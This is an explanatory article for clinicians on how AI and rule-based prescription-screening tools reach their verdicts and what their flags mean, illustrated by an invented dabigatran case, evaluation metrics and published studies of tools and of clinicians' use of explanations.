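# What clinicians need to know about the logic of an AI tool that screens prescriptions

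## What is prescription screening, and why would an AI tool have to explain itself?

Prescription screening means checking that a prescription serves its clinical purpose and suits the patient's profile and history. Doctors and pharmacists do this by comparing the prescription with the patient's record, and software now does part of the work. A screening tool analyzes the prescription and the record and gives the clinician a result, which may be "confirm", "reject", a risk score or no alert. Some tools apply rules written by experts. Others use a statistical model trained on past prescriptions, and these are what people usually mean by an AI tool. With either kind, a doctor or pharmacist must still decide whether the result is right.

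Screening tools are a type of clinical decision support software. *Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice* (Marshall, 2026) defines clinical decision support as resources that bring together patient information, clinical knowledge and evidence at the point of care, and notes that the National Health Service (NHS) in Britain increasingly builds such tools into its digital systems.

The case for screening rests on how often medicines cause preventable harm. The best recent figure comes from *Global burden of preventable medication-related harm in health care* (Panagioti, Hodkinson and colleagues, 2024), a review for the World Health Organization (WHO) that pooled 100 studies with 487,162 patients. One patient in 20 suffered preventable harm from medication; in geriatric units, the figure was 17%. About a quarter of the preventable harm was severe or potentially life-threatening,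 and about half (53%) arose when a clinician ordered or prescribed the drug, the stage that screening is meant to make safer. The review counted harm as preventable if it had an identifiable cause that someone could have changed, and if better processes and adherence to guidelines could stop it from recurring. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, so the figure of one in 20 may not hold for a family doctor's patients. At the launch of the review, WHO's *Medication safety webinar* (2024) attributed nearly half of all preventable harm in medical care to medicines and other treatments.

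Medication errors are far more common than the harm they cause. Elliott, Camacho and Faria (2020), in *Economic analysis of the prevalence and clinical and economic burden*, produced a national estimate for England from British error rates in primary care, hospitals and nursing homes. AHRQ PSNet's *Prevalence and Economic Burden of Medication Errors in the NHS England* cites a report by the same group that estimated 237 million medication errors a year, of which 66 million might matter clinically. The number of deaths is less certain. BMJ Group's *Avoidable consequences cost NHS upwards of £98 million and 1700+ lives* (2020) gives a little over 1,700 a year, mostly from gut bleeding in people taking anti-inflammatory painkillers, aspirin or the blood thinner warfarin. Bone (2026), in *Are electronic prescribing systems as safe as we think?*, reports 712 deaths caused by errors and another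 1,708 to which errors contributed. These figures conflict, so the death toll is best read as an order of magnitude.

### One prescription, from prescriber to patient

In this invented example, a 79-year-old woman who weighs 52 kg has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that allows clots to form in the heart and so raises the risk of stroke. Her doctor prescribes 110 mg of dabigatran (brand name Pradaxa) twice daily. Dabigatran is an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting.

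The doctor makes the first check while writing the prescription, considering whether the drug treats the patient's condition, whether the dose is right, and whether anything in the patient's record is a reason not to prescribe it. In NHS hospitals, an electronic prescribing system automates some of this, but Bone points out that prescribing errors are still a significant source of preventable harm.

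The pharmacist then checks again, which the law requires in some places. In the US state of New Hampshire, the Pharmacy Board's *Prospective Drug Review* rule requires pharmacists to review the patient record and each prescription for a fixed list of problems: overuse or underuse, duplication, conflict with a disease, interactions, wrong dose or duration, allergy and misuse. The federal rule for Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, requires a similar screening before the pharmacy fills each prescription (eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations). AHCCCS, Arizona's Medicaid agency, adds interactions with over-the-counter medicines.

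For dabigatran, the European Medicines Agency's *Summary of Product Characteristics*, which is the official EU label, supplies the content of each check.

| Check | What the clinician looks for with dabigatran |
|---|---|
| Indication | Atrial fibrillation without a valve cause, plus at least one risk factor for stroke, such as an age of 75 or more |
| Dose | 150 mg twice daily as the standard; 110 mg twice daily from the age of 80 or alongside the heart drug verapamil; a choice between the two at 75 to 80 |
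| Organ function | Kidneys that clear at least 30 mL/min; no liver disease likely to shorten life |
| Interactions | No dronedarone, ciclosporin, itraconazole or ketoconazole tablets; caution with anti-inflammatory painkillers and some antidepressants |
| Allergy | No earlier reaction to dabigatran or to another ingredient of the capsule |
| Duplication | No second anticoagulant, except in special cases such as a switch from one to the other |
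| History | No active bleeding, recent brain haemorrhage or artificial heart valve that requires anticoagulants |

Duplication can involve different drugs. The Medicaid rule covers two or more drugs of the same class whose combined daily dose endangers the patient, or raises costs without adding any benefit.

Pharmacies divide this work in different ways. The Alberta College of Pharmacy separates appropriateness, which the pharmacist judges, from accuracy, which a technician can verify by checking that the right capsules, in the right strength, are under the right name. The General Pharmaceutical Council, the British regulator, cites as good practice a pharmacy whose staff wrote on every prescription who had screened it, assembled it, checked it for accuracy and handed it out. That pharmacy sent its queries to the clinician concerned and did not supply the medicine until the clinician had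 answered.

Software was part of this chain well before AI was. In British Columbia, a provincial network called PharmaNet compares each new prescription with the patient's current medicines and past adverse reactions, and reports interactions, duplicates and doses that look too high or too low. The College of Pharmacists of British Columbia requires a pharmacist to assess that output for every prescription, including refills. The pharmacist therefore needs some basis for judging it.

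The patient comes last, and she may know things that nobody entered in the record. She can tell the pharmacist that she takes ibuprofen for her knees, or that she was ill three weeks ago.

### The kidney calculation

The illness matters because of how the body disposes of dabigatran. The drug leaves mainly through the kidneys, and if they work poorly it builds up in the blood and makes bleeding more likely. Clinicians measure this by creatinine clearance, the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys clear of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, each minute. They rarely measure it directly. They estimate it from one blood test with the Cockcroft-Gault formula, the method that the European Medicines Agency specifies for this drug:

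creatinine clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight (kg) × constant ÷ serum creatinine (µmol/L)

The constant is 1.04 for women and 1.23 for men. The invented patient's record holds a serum creatinine of 130 µmol/L, which gives

(140 − 79) × 52 × 1.04 ÷ 130 ≈ 25 mL/min.

Under the EU label, patients with a clearance below 30 mL/min should not take dabigatran. The British label, available on emc, an online collection of UK medicine labels, sets the same limit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) label, *PRADAXA (dabigatran etexilate) capsules, for oral use*, does not list poor kidney function as a contraindication. For atrial fibrillation, it allows 75 mg twice daily at a clearance of 15 to 30 mL/min and 150 mg twice daily above that. If a patient with atrial fibrillation and a clearance of 20 mL/min were prescribed 150 mg twice daily, the problem on the pharmacists' list would therefore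 be a conflict with a disease in Europe but a wrong dose in the United States.

The laboratory measured the creatinine value of 130 µmol/L three weeks ago, during her illness. Dehydration or infection can raise creatinine temporarily, and the formula assumes a stable level, so a single value from a sick week can be misleading. A newer test, taken after she recovered, shows 85 µmol/L, for which the same formula gives about 39 mL/min.

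| Creatinine | Clearance | EU label | US label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 µmol/L, three weeks old, during an illness | about 25 mL/min | no dabigatran | 75 mg twice daily |
| 85 µmol/L, after recovery | about 39 mL/min | 150 mg or 110 mg twice daily, after weighing her risks of clotting and bleeding | 150 mg twice daily |

The dose that her doctor chose, 110 mg twice daily, appears in only one of the four cells. In the US the 110 mg capsule has no place in the treatment of atrial fibrillation; for adults, FDA approves that strength only after hip replacement. (The table assumes that she takes no interacting drug.)

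### What a bare "reject" leaves out

If a screening tool returns only "reject" for this prescription, the verdict is correct in three of the four cells, but for a different reason in each. With the old creatinine result, a European clinician should choose another drug and an American one should lower the dose. With the new result, the American clinician should raise the dose, while the European one should overrule the tool, provided that the lower dose suits the patient's risks. A clinician can't tell from "reject" alone which of these situations applies.

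To find out which situation applies, the clinician first has to check the input. The tool may have flagged the prescription for a reason unrelated to the patient's kidneys, since a second anticoagulant on the medication list or an allergy entry would produce the same output. If the kidneys are the reason, the result depends on age, weight and creatinine, and an error in any of them can move the patient across the threshold of 30 mL/min. At her age and weight, her creatinine clearance falls below that threshold once her creatinine reaches 110 µmol/L.

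The date of the creatinine result also matters. Both values are genuine, and both may be in her record. A tool can use the older one for a mundane reason, for example because the newer result came from a laboratory whose system does not feed into the hospital's. Someone who saw only the word "reject" would not know this had happened.

The remaining item is the source of the limit. A figure of 30 mL/min could come from the EU label, a hospital's own policy or a software supplier's database, and a tool built for one market may be used in another. A trained model may have no explicit limit, only a pattern learned from what earlier clinicians accepted.

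A pharmacist who approves a prescription that the tool rightly rejected may expose the patient to a serious bleed, while one who accepts a mistaken rejection may leave her without protection against stroke. The danger is more immediate if she already takes the drug and her doctor stops it. Dabigatran carries a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, that stopping it early raises the risk of clots.

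### Explaining a verdict and disclosing a tool

An explanation is information given to the clinician about why the tool reached a verdict. Transparency is disclosure of the purpose, data, method, performance and limits of the tool as a whole. A clinician can have one without the other. If a supplier published a full account of its tool, including the fact that its kidney limits follow the EU label, a pharmacist who had read it would know where the limit of 30 came from, but not which creatinine value the tool had used this morning. Conversely, a tool could display the creatinine value and its date for every patient while its supplier did not disclose how often the verdicts are wrong.

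Researchers commonly distinguish five kinds of explanation, and the invented case can illustrate them all.

- A local explanation is an account of which facts about this patient and prescription drove this verdict, such as a creatinine of 130 µmol/L from three weeks ago and a resulting clearance of 25 mL/min.
- A global explanation is an account of which factors or rules govern the tool's verdicts in general, for example that it rejects dabigatran for every adult with a clearance below 30 mL/min.
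- A counterfactual explanation states what would have to be different for the verdict to change, here a creatinine of 109 µmol/L or less.
- An example-based explanation shows similar past cases in support of the verdict, perhaps other women of about 80 with weak kidneys whose pharmacists had stopped the drug.
- Confidence is the tool's stated probability that its verdict is right, say 92%.

The global explanation does not quite fit this scheme, because it describes the tool in general and so overlaps with transparency. The kinds also differ in how much they would help this pharmacist. A local explanation that includes the date of the blood test is the most likely to make somebody look for a newer one, whereas a confidence of 92% would not. All of them are useful only to the extent that they are faithful, meaning that they report what produced the verdict.

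### Two ways to misjudge a tool, and two ways to measure it

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong verdict because the tool gave it. A European pharmacist would be over-relying on the tool if they cancelled the dabigatran because of its "reject" verdict, without reading the creatinine of 85 in the record. Under-reliance is rejecting a right verdict from the tool. If there had been no newer test and no sign of recovery, a pharmacist who dismissed the same "reject" as another false alarm would have been under-relying on it. Trust calibration means matching reliance to reliability, so that clinicians accept right verdicts and reject wrong ones. It is the main thing that explanations are supposed to improve.

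How much a tool should be relied on depends partly on its record. A tool flags a prescription by marking it for human attention, and two figures describe how well it does this. Sensitivity is the share of wrong prescriptions that the tool flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged prescriptions that are wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prescriptions are wrong, and a tool flags 50 prescriptions, including 15 of the wrong ones. Its sensitivity is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and its positive predictive value is 15 out of 50, or 30%. The tool misses five wrong prescriptions and flags 35 correct ones.

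Figures like these are part of transparency, and they give a clinician a fair idea of how suspicious to be of flags in general. But the clinician can't tell from them whether the flag for the woman on dabigatran is one of the 15 useful ones or one of the 35 needless ones. To work that out, the pharmacist needs her creatinine, its date and the limit, and has to do this kind of check for each of the 50 flags.

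## How do screening tools reach a verdict, and what does a flag mean?

A flag's meaning depends on which of three basic designs the tool uses. The oldest applies rules that experts wrote. Outlier detection learns what doctors usually prescribe to similar patients and flags departures from that pattern. A classifier learns from past orders that pharmacists changed and flags new orders that resemble them. Some recent tools combine rules with a classifier.

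Any of these tools could return "reject" for the woman on dabigatran. Depending on the tool's design, "reject" would mean that her prescription breaks a rule, is unusual, or resembles orders that pharmacists changed. Evidence that refutes one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others.

The table shows each design's inputs and outputs. A training label is the answer that developers attach to each past case so that a model can learn to predict it.

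| | Rules | Outlier detection | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The prescription, the patient's record and a knowledge base of limits and interactions | The prescription, whatever patient data the developers chose, and past prescriptions | The same kinds of data, plus a record of what pharmacists did |
| Training label | None, because experts write the rules | None, because the model takes past prescriptions as they stand | Whether a pharmacist intervened |
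| Output | A flag tied to a particular rule | A flag for an improbable order | A risk score, with a flag above some cut-off |
| What a flag claims | "This breaks a rule" | "This is unusual" | "This resembles orders that pharmacists changed" |

### Rules and the knowledge base behind them

For the woman on dabigatran, a rule-based tool would do the same kidney calculation as a pharmacist and compare the result with the limit in its knowledge base. It can also print the rule, the value and the limit, which are the true basis for its verdict.

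The newest evaluation of such rules comes from South Korea. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for anticoagulants, including dabigatran, that combines rules with a classifier. The tool has 44 rules about patient factors such as diagnosis, age, weight and kidney function, and 1,129 about drug interactions. The team took the rules from Korean drug labels and large drug databases.

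Even explicit rules produced errors at first. In two rounds of pilot testing, pharmacists judged 583 of 667 alerts (87%) technically correct, meaning that the tool had applied its logic as intended to the patient's actual data. The faults included outdated laboratory results, as in the invented case, and miscalculated treatment durations. The team revised nine rules and added six.

Some inputs are guesses. The right dose of dabigatran depends on why the patient takes it, and hospital records often don't link a drug to a diagnosis. The Korean tool therefore infers the reason by looking first for a recent blood clot in a vein, then for an order from the orthopaedic service around the time of an operation. If it finds neither, it defaults to atrial fibrillation. For the newer anticoagulants, which include dabigatran, the inferred reason matched the one documented by pharmacists for 252 of 284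 prescriptions (89%). If the woman with atrial fibrillation went into hospital for a new hip and the orthopaedic team reordered her dabigatran, the tool could treat the order as short-term clot prevention after surgery and apply the wrong dosing rule. A clinician would spot this only if the tool's explanation included the inferred reason.

A correct rule can also apply to a prescription that needs no change. In a later check at the hospital where the team developed the tool, all 88 alerts were technically correct, but only 12 required a pharmacist to intervene. Three-quarters of the 88 alerts came from rules. Interaction alerts were the largest category of rule-based alerts overall, and few of them led to any action. Jeong and colleagues also cite earlier research on rule-based alerts in general. Clinicians in large South Korean hospitals overrode 73% of the alerts from the national screening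 system, and studies elsewhere found override rates between 62% and 95%.

The other weakness of rule-based tools is that they can find only the errors people have already programmed them to look for, as *Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (2020) points out.

### Outlier detection and what counts as similar

*Better medicine through machine learning* describes how outlier detection works. Developers use past prescriptions to estimate how likely an event is in a given context, such as a particular dose for a patient with particular characteristics. The tool then flags a new order if its probability in that context is very small. Developers do not label which past prescriptions were wrong.

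The result depends on what the developers include in the context. The US label reserves the 75 mg dose of dabigatran for patients with atrial fibrillation and a clearance of 15 to 30 mL/min. Suppose a hospital's records hold 10,000 dabigatran orders, 40 of them for 75 mg, and the tool flags any dose with a probability below 1%. If it compares all patients on dabigatran, the 75 mg dose has a probability of 0.4% and gets a flag, even when it is the right dose for the patient. If it compares only the 50 patients with a clearance of 15 to 30 mL/min, 38 of whom received 75 mg, the probability is 76% and the dose gets no flag.

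The tool can also miss errors that doctors make often. Suppose that a European hospital has treated 100 patients with atrial fibrillation and a clearance below 30 mL/min, and that its doctors gave dabigatran to 20 of them, against the label. The tool would put the probability of dabigatran for such a patient at 20% and let the next order through. Jeong and colleagues cite an analysis in which 24% of prescriptions of the newer anticoagulants for atrial fibrillation departed from the label, and 32% in Asia. They also cite meta-analyses that link doses below the label with more strokes and no fewer major bleeds. A tool that learned from records like these would accept many of the low doses as normal.

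An outlier detector can show that few comparable patients received this order. If its developers modelled the drug and the dose separately, it can also show which of the two was rare. But it can't show why doctors avoid an order, which might be because of danger, price or local habit.

MedAware, an Israeli company, sells a tool of this kind. According to *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* (2021), the tool was probably the first commercial system to use machine learning against prescription errors. Its main evaluations are several years old. In *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system*, Schiff, Volk and colleagues (2017) applied it to five years of records from 747,985 patients. Patients' charts supported 75% of the alerts, and 75% of those were clinically useful, so 56% of all alerts were both supported and useful.

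Segal and colleagues then tried MedAware in an Israeli hospital, where it screened 78,017 prescriptions and issued 282 alerts (0.4%). Doctors stopped or changed 135 of the prescriptions. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* notes that the report on that trial doesn't describe the machine learning behind the alerts, probably for commercial reasons. A doctor who received an alert could know that the order was unusual without knowing which patients the tool had used for comparison.

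The 2020 evaluation compared MedAware with the existing rule-based system at two academic medical centres in Boston. MedAware generated 10,668 alerts, and the existing system would not have produced 68.2% of them. Reviewers checked a random sample against the charts and found 92% accurate on the structured data and 79.7% clinically valid. The comparison doesn't show how many errors the existing system caught that MedAware missed.

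MedAware is still in use, though most of the evidence for its current deployments predates them. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a January 2026 article, describes its use at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, where it generated close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based system and led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes. MedAware also names Ballad Health, a hospital group in the United States, as a partner.

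### Unusual orders in a Montréal hospital

The most detailed public test of what "unusual" means to pharmacists took place in a mother-and-child hospital in Montréal. In *Comparison of pharmacist evaluation of medication orders with predictions*, Hogue, Chen and colleagues (2020) built several models from 2.8 million medication orders recorded there between 2005 and 2018. The input was the patient's pharmacological profile, a list of current drugs and their dosage forms. It did not include dose, route or frequency, so the models could not have detected a tenfold overdose.

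The best model was based on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short numerical summary and then rebuilds the input from that summary. The network rebuilds a drug list well if it was trained on many similar ones, so a list it rebuilds badly is probably atypical. The researchers retrained the model every month on the latest ten years of data to limit drift, the loss of accuracy as patients, drugs or practice change.

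Between April and August 2020, 25 pharmacists rated 12,471 orders and 1,356 profiles. An order was atypical if, in the pharmacist's opinion, it did not fit usual prescribing patterns, and a profile was atypical if it contained at least one such order. After giving their ratings, the pharmacists saw the prediction for each profile and recorded whether they agreed with it.

The study summarised performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines positive predictive value (PPV) and sensitivity:

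F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity ÷ (PPV + sensitivity)

F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV, which stays close to the lower of the two. A tool can't have a high F1 if it flags everything, which lowers its PPV, or if it flags only a few obvious cases, which lowers its sensitivity. The imaginary tool with a sensitivity of 75% and a PPV of 30% has an F1 of 0.43.

| | Single orders | Profiles, before pharmacists saw the prediction | Profiles, after they saw it |
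|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged, pharmacist rated atypical | 166 | 195 | 263 |
| Model flagged, pharmacist rated typical | 304 | 201 | 133 |
| Model did not flag, pharmacist rated atypical | 465 | 66 | 38 |
| Model did not flag, pharmacist rated typical | 11,536 | 894 | 922 |
| PPV | 35% | 49% | 66% |
| Sensitivity | 26% | 75% | 87% |
| F1 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

For single orders, roughly two flags in three were false alarms, and the model missed three-quarters of the orders that pharmacists found atypical. These errors would not have been clear from simple accuracy, because only one order in 20 was atypical. The model agreed with the pharmacists on 94% of orders, but a tool that never flagged anything would have agreed on 95%. F1 leaves out the many ordinary orders that a tool correctly ignores. It also treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which few clinicians would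 accept for a drug that can cause a serious bleed.

Profiles gave better results, partly because atypical ones were more common (19%). The rise to 0.75 after the pharmacists saw the predictions is harder to interpret. Hogue and colleagues take it as a sign that pharmacists agreed well with the model. Some may have noticed something they had overlooked, and others may have deferred to the tool. The study had no independent standard for distinguishing corrected oversights from deference.

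Nine of the fifteen pharmacists in the focus groups preferred predictions for single orders over predictions for whole profiles. Nobody had told them that the order predictions were less accurate. The preference makes sense, because when a profile is flagged, the pharmacist still has to work out which drug is unusual. The groups did not trust the order predictions much, but were content to use them as a safeguard against missing something unusual. They also found the model useful for deciding which patients to see first and for catching errors in dosage form.

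Some pharmacists also said they may have rated how appropriate orders were instead of how usual, which the researchers think may have lowered the scores. If trained raters with the definition in front of them confused "unusual" with "wrong", a busy colleague who sees only a flag is likely to do the same. Hogue and colleagues concluded that the model should not be used alone, because prescribing patterns include legitimate rare orders and poor common ones, and suggested combining it with rules.

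### Classifiers and the pharmacists they learn from

A classifier needs past cases with known answers, and hospitals have these in the interventions their pharmacists record. *Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 22 studies, found that earlier research on medication errors relied almost entirely on outlier detection and that supervised models spread from 2021. It suggests that the early studies lacked good labels.

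One of the largest studies, *Using machine learning to predict pharmaceutical interventions* (Johns, Guendouz and colleagues, 2025), used 2,059,847 prescription lines from a university hospital in Strasbourg. Each line is one drug in a patient's regimen, and pharmacists had intervened on 260,611 lines (12.7%). The better of two models added together the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which sorts prescriptions by a series of simple questions about the inputs.

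The inputs were the patient's age and sex, the hospital department, the drug and its class, the route of administration and eight blood tests, including creatinine. They did not include the dose or the patient's weight. The researchers reduced each blood test to one of four codes: missing, below the standard range, within it or above it. The invented patient's creatinine of 130 µmol/L would be coded "above", as would a value of 400. The model would have neither her weight nor her exact creatinine, so it could not calculate her clearance of 25 mL/min and flag her for it. Methods such as SHAP, which divides a score among the inputs, could at most show that a high creatinine had raised her risk score.

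The label loses information too. When a Strasbourg pharmacist intervened, they wrote a short comment explaining the problem and proposing a change. For training, the researchers reduced each comment to a 1 and every line without a comment to a 0. A dose too high for the patient's kidneys and a duplicated drug both became a 1, so the model's output doesn't show what the pharmacist objected to.

A 0 is also ambiguous. It may mean that the prescription was right, that the pharmacist missed an error, or that the pharmacist resolved an error by telephone and never recorded it. In the main Korean hospital's routine records for 2020, 1.1% of anticoagulant orders were marked as errors. When at least two pharmacists reviewed every order on two days in 2024, they found errors in 2.6%, and the same kind of review at two other hospitals found errors in between 5% and 13%. Jeong and colleagues attribute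 the variation partly to real differences in prescribing and partly to how closely pharmacists check. If a hospital's pharmacists rarely checked kidney function before approving dabigatran, a classifier trained on their work would learn to classify such orders as correct.

Labels also differ from one tool to the next. Hêche and colleagues list models that learned from pharmacists' questions about doses, later dose corrections, and orders the prescriber voided. Expert reviewers produce more reliable labels, but their time is expensive, so the datasets they label tend to be small.

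Some classifiers may flag a prescription for reasons unrelated to the patient's condition. NYU Tandon's *Physicians' behaviors are nearly all AI needs* describes a model that uses the ordering clinician's behaviour and its context to predict which orders need a pharmacist's attention. Martina Balestra and her team built it from two weeks of data at an academic medical centre. The design protects patients' privacy and may well pick out risky orders, but a pharmacist would not find the cause of a flag in the patient's blood tests.

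### How to read a classifier's score

For the Strasbourg model, Johns and colleagues report a PPV of 80%, a sensitivity of 46% and an F1 of 0.58. The model missed more than half of the prescriptions that pharmacists had acted on. The PPV may also be too high. Johns and colleagues write in one place that the test data kept their natural proportions and in another that they oversampled the data, adding extra copies of the problem cases. The published figures are consistent only if about a fifth of the test prescriptions had an intervention. At the hospital's real intervention rate of 12.7%, the same sensitivity and specificity (the share of unproblematic prescriptions that the model left alone, 97%) would give a PPV of about 70%.

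Rebalanced training data also affect the score. The researchers trained the model on a set in which half of the prescriptions had an intervention, to give it enough examples of them. Unless its scores are corrected, a model that fits such a set perfectly will overstate the probability of an intervention in a hospital where the true share is one in eight. A raw score of 80% would correspond to a real probability of about 37%. Even a corrected score gives the probability that a pharmacist would intervene, not the probability of harm.

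Another common measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), can also mislead. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen problem prescription higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If real problems are rare enough, a model can have a high AUROC even though most of its flags are wrong. Hêche and colleagues list a Japanese model for doses of the steroid prednisolone with an AUROC of 0.92 and a sensitivity of 95%, but a PPV of 1.3%, which means that about 987 of every 1,000 flags were wrong.

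Early evidence suggests that classifiers can help in practice. *Pharmacist-led surgical medicines prescription optimization and prediction service improves patient outcomes* (2025) reports that the share of pharmacists' recommendations that doctors accepted rose from 43.9% to 71.3% after one hospital introduced a model. The service also involved more active work by pharmacists, so the model may account for only part of the increase.

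### Hybrids of rules and machine learning

Corny, Rajkumar and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning–based clinical decision support system to identify prescriptions*, combined rules with a classifier to decide which prescriptions a pharmacist should check first. Rules are useful because many of the most serious errors are rare, so a classifier has few examples to learn from and may never learn the pattern. An expert can write a rule even for an error that has not yet occurred in that hospital. The classifier can also cover combinations of circumstances for which nobody has written a rule. Jeong and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.81 for this French tool.

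Their own tool, whose evaluation appeared in September 2026, combines rules with a classifier. The classifier learned from 75,200 anticoagulant orders, labeled by whether they required an intervention because of a dosing or unit error, a duplication or a safety-related discontinuation. If an order breaks a rule, the tool assigns it a probability of 1. Otherwise, the tool uses the classifier's estimate.

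A clinician could easily mistake that 1 for certainty. In the first round of testing at one outside hospital, the rules produced 108 of the 117 alerts, but only 22 alerts required an intervention. So at most about one in five of the orders with a "probability" of 1 needed a pharmacist to act. The 1 means that a rule applied, while a 0.6 from the classifier is a prediction, so they shouldn't be read on the same scale. Clinicians can tell them apart because the tool records which part triggered each alert, along with the broken rule or the predicted risk.

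| Test | Prescriptions | Alerts | Alerts that required an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development hospital | 466 | 88 | 12 (14%) |
| Outside hospital B | 966 | 310 | 82 (26%) |
| Outside hospital C, first round | 417 | 117 | 22 (19%) |
| Outside hospital C, second round | 31 | 7 | 4 (57%) |

Tools in this field are rarely tested outside the hospital that developed them. When this one was, the classifier accounted for 39% of the alerts in hospital B, compared with 26% in the developers' own hospital. Jeong and colleagues think missing laboratory results were the likely cause, so some of those flags may have meant little more than "this patient has no recent blood test". A missing test is worth knowing about when a patient takes an anticoagulant, but a pharmacist who reads the flag as "wrong dose" will waste time. The study did not measure whether the tool prevented any bleeds or strokes.

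### The dabigatran order under each design

Suppose a European pharmacist receives a flag on the 110 mg order from each type of tool in turn. The rule-based flag is the easiest to resolve. It indicates that the patient's clearance is below the 30 mL/min limit, but the newer creatinine result shows that this is false. Without that result, the pharmacist would accept the flag and know how to respond.

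New data may not settle an outlier flag. The flag means that few patients like this woman receive this order, which can remain true after the pharmacist has confirmed that the order is right. To interpret it, the pharmacist needs to know how the tool decided which patients were like her. A tool that compares only dose and daily frequency, as one Brazilian detector did, would pass a standard dose of dabigatran whatever the state of her kidneys. If the tool compared her with other patients who have a low clearance, the flag is a reason to check her blood test. In the US, the same flag could arise because hardly anyone there takes 110 mg for atrial fibrillation, and in that case the order would be wrong as well as unusual.

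A flag from the classifier means that pharmacists often intervened on orders with similar features. With the Strasbourg inputs, these might be an anticoagulant, an age of 79 and a high creatinine. The flag is a good reason to look at her record, but it doesn't show what to change, because some of those pharmacists will have lowered a dose, others will have raised one, and others will have stopped the drug. Her department may also affect the score. In Strasbourg, pharmacists intervened on 16.9% of prescription lines in traumatology and 7.3% in geriatrics, and the department was among the most important inputs. The same order for the same woman could therefore get a higher score in traumatology after a fall than on the geriatric ward.

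A screen that labels all three flags "high risk" doesn't show how they differ. A pharmacist may then mistake the outlier flag for a rule violation and cancel a sound but rare treatment, or dismiss a rule violation as unusual but harmless and leave the woman at risk of bleeding.

### What the absence of a flag means

Most prescriptions pass through a screening tool without a flag, and clinicians may come to treat that as approval. Zavaleta-Monestel, Mora-Jiménez and Arguedas-Chacón (2026), in *When Silence Signals Safety*, warn that when a hospital relies on a tool to sort prescriptions or suppress alerts, clinicians can start to infer that a prescription is safe instead of actively judging whether it is. Their article is an editorial and presents no data, but the tools' designs support the concern, because the absence of a flag does not establish that a prescription is right. If a rule-based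 tool raises no flag, the prescription broke none of the tool's rules. If an outlier detector raises none, the prescription was common enough, and if a classifier raises none, the prescription did not look like those pharmacists had changed before.

We often don't know how many errors a tool misses. Hêche and colleagues found that studies of outlier detection usually reported a high PPV, often above 75%, but did not systematically measure sensitivity. To measure sensitivity, researchers have to review the prescriptions that the tool did not flag, which is slow. Jeong and colleagues did this review and found no missed errors among 1,880 prescriptions. But the development hospital had only 12 errors, so the true sensitivity there could be as low as 74%.

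*Assessment of a hybrid decision support system using machine learning* (2022), a French study of daily practice, examined whether pharmacists could safely skip the prescriptions that a hybrid tool scored as low risk. These made up 55% of all orders, in a hospital that did not have enough pharmacists to review everything. The low-risk group contained three severe errors, against 50 in the high-risk group, and the tool could not have detected two of the three with its settings at the time. It also could not detect a missing drug. If the woman's doctor had forgotten to prescribe any anticoagulant, the tool would have had no order to flag and would have missed her risk of stroke.

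## What do clinicians ask to know?

In *An Analysis of Physician Attitudes Regarding Computer-Based Clinical Consultation Systems*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked physicians what they would demand of a computer that gave clinical advice, and the ability to explain that advice ranked first. This result does not show what an explanation should contain. For prescription screening, the closest evidence comes from two British studies in which doctors and pharmacists judged chemotherapy prescriptions with the help of an AI tool.

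### Ten chemotherapy prescriptions

Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2021) recruited 24 people from oncology departments in three UK organisations for the earlier study, *Explainable recommendation*. All had used clinical decision support software and had experience of screening prescriptions. Sixteen worked through ten cases while thinking aloud, and the other eight joined design sessions later.

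The tool was a mock-up that resembled the systems participants used at work. Participants clicked on a prescription to see the patient's profile, a verdict (confirm or reject) and an explanation, then accepted or rejected the verdict. Naiseh's research protocol (2021), also titled *Explainable recommendation*, describes the ten cases. Each of the five kinds of explanation (local, global, counterfactual, example-based and confidence) appeared twice, once with a right verdict and once with a wrong one. Medical experts decided which verdicts were right, and the researchers looked for borderline cases so that the answer would not be obvious. Each session lasted just under an hour and ended with an interview, in which participants explained the verdicts in their own words and described what they would have done in their own clinic.

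The protocol includes four of the patient profiles. One describes a 47-year-old man with a count of 0.9 for neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) and 74 for platelets. Chemotherapy suppresses the bone marrow, so low counts are a common reason to delay a dose, and the clinician has to decide whether these are too low. As with dabigatran, the verdict depends on a laboratory value and a limit.

The five kinds of explanation came from published research, not from clinicians. The team searched four computer-science databases in January 2019, screened 1,285 papers, kept 190, and sorted the methods that can explain any type of model into five classes. The participants were therefore reacting to explanations that engineers already knew how to produce, and they went on to ask for several things that were not among the five.

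### Why clinicians skipped or misapplied the explanations

Many participants decided without reading the explanation properly. Naiseh and colleagues give five reasons: the clinicians were not curious about the explanation, felt that it slowed their work, expected it to repeat what they knew, found it too complex, or could not connect it to the case. One said she was not interested because she did not feel it "could add something new to me". Another skipped the global explanation and later could not remember it, while a third skipped two explanations and still recalled their gist.

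Skipping the explanation is sometimes reasonable. A pharmacist who has already found the newer creatinine result of 85 µmol/L in the record of the woman on dabigatran would learn little from a chart of reasons for the "reject". Skipping it is more dangerous when clinicians only assume they know the reason. A clinician who sees "reject" beside a 79-year-old's anticoagulant may assume the problem is her kidney function, find it adequate and approve the order, although the tool had flagged a second anticoagulant on her list.

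Some of the other participants misunderstood the explanations, and some read them only to confirm what they had already decided. Interest also faded over the session. One participant skipped an explanation because it seemed similar to the previous one. This happened in an hour-long session with ten cases, far fewer than the hundreds of prescriptions a pharmacy can handle in a day.

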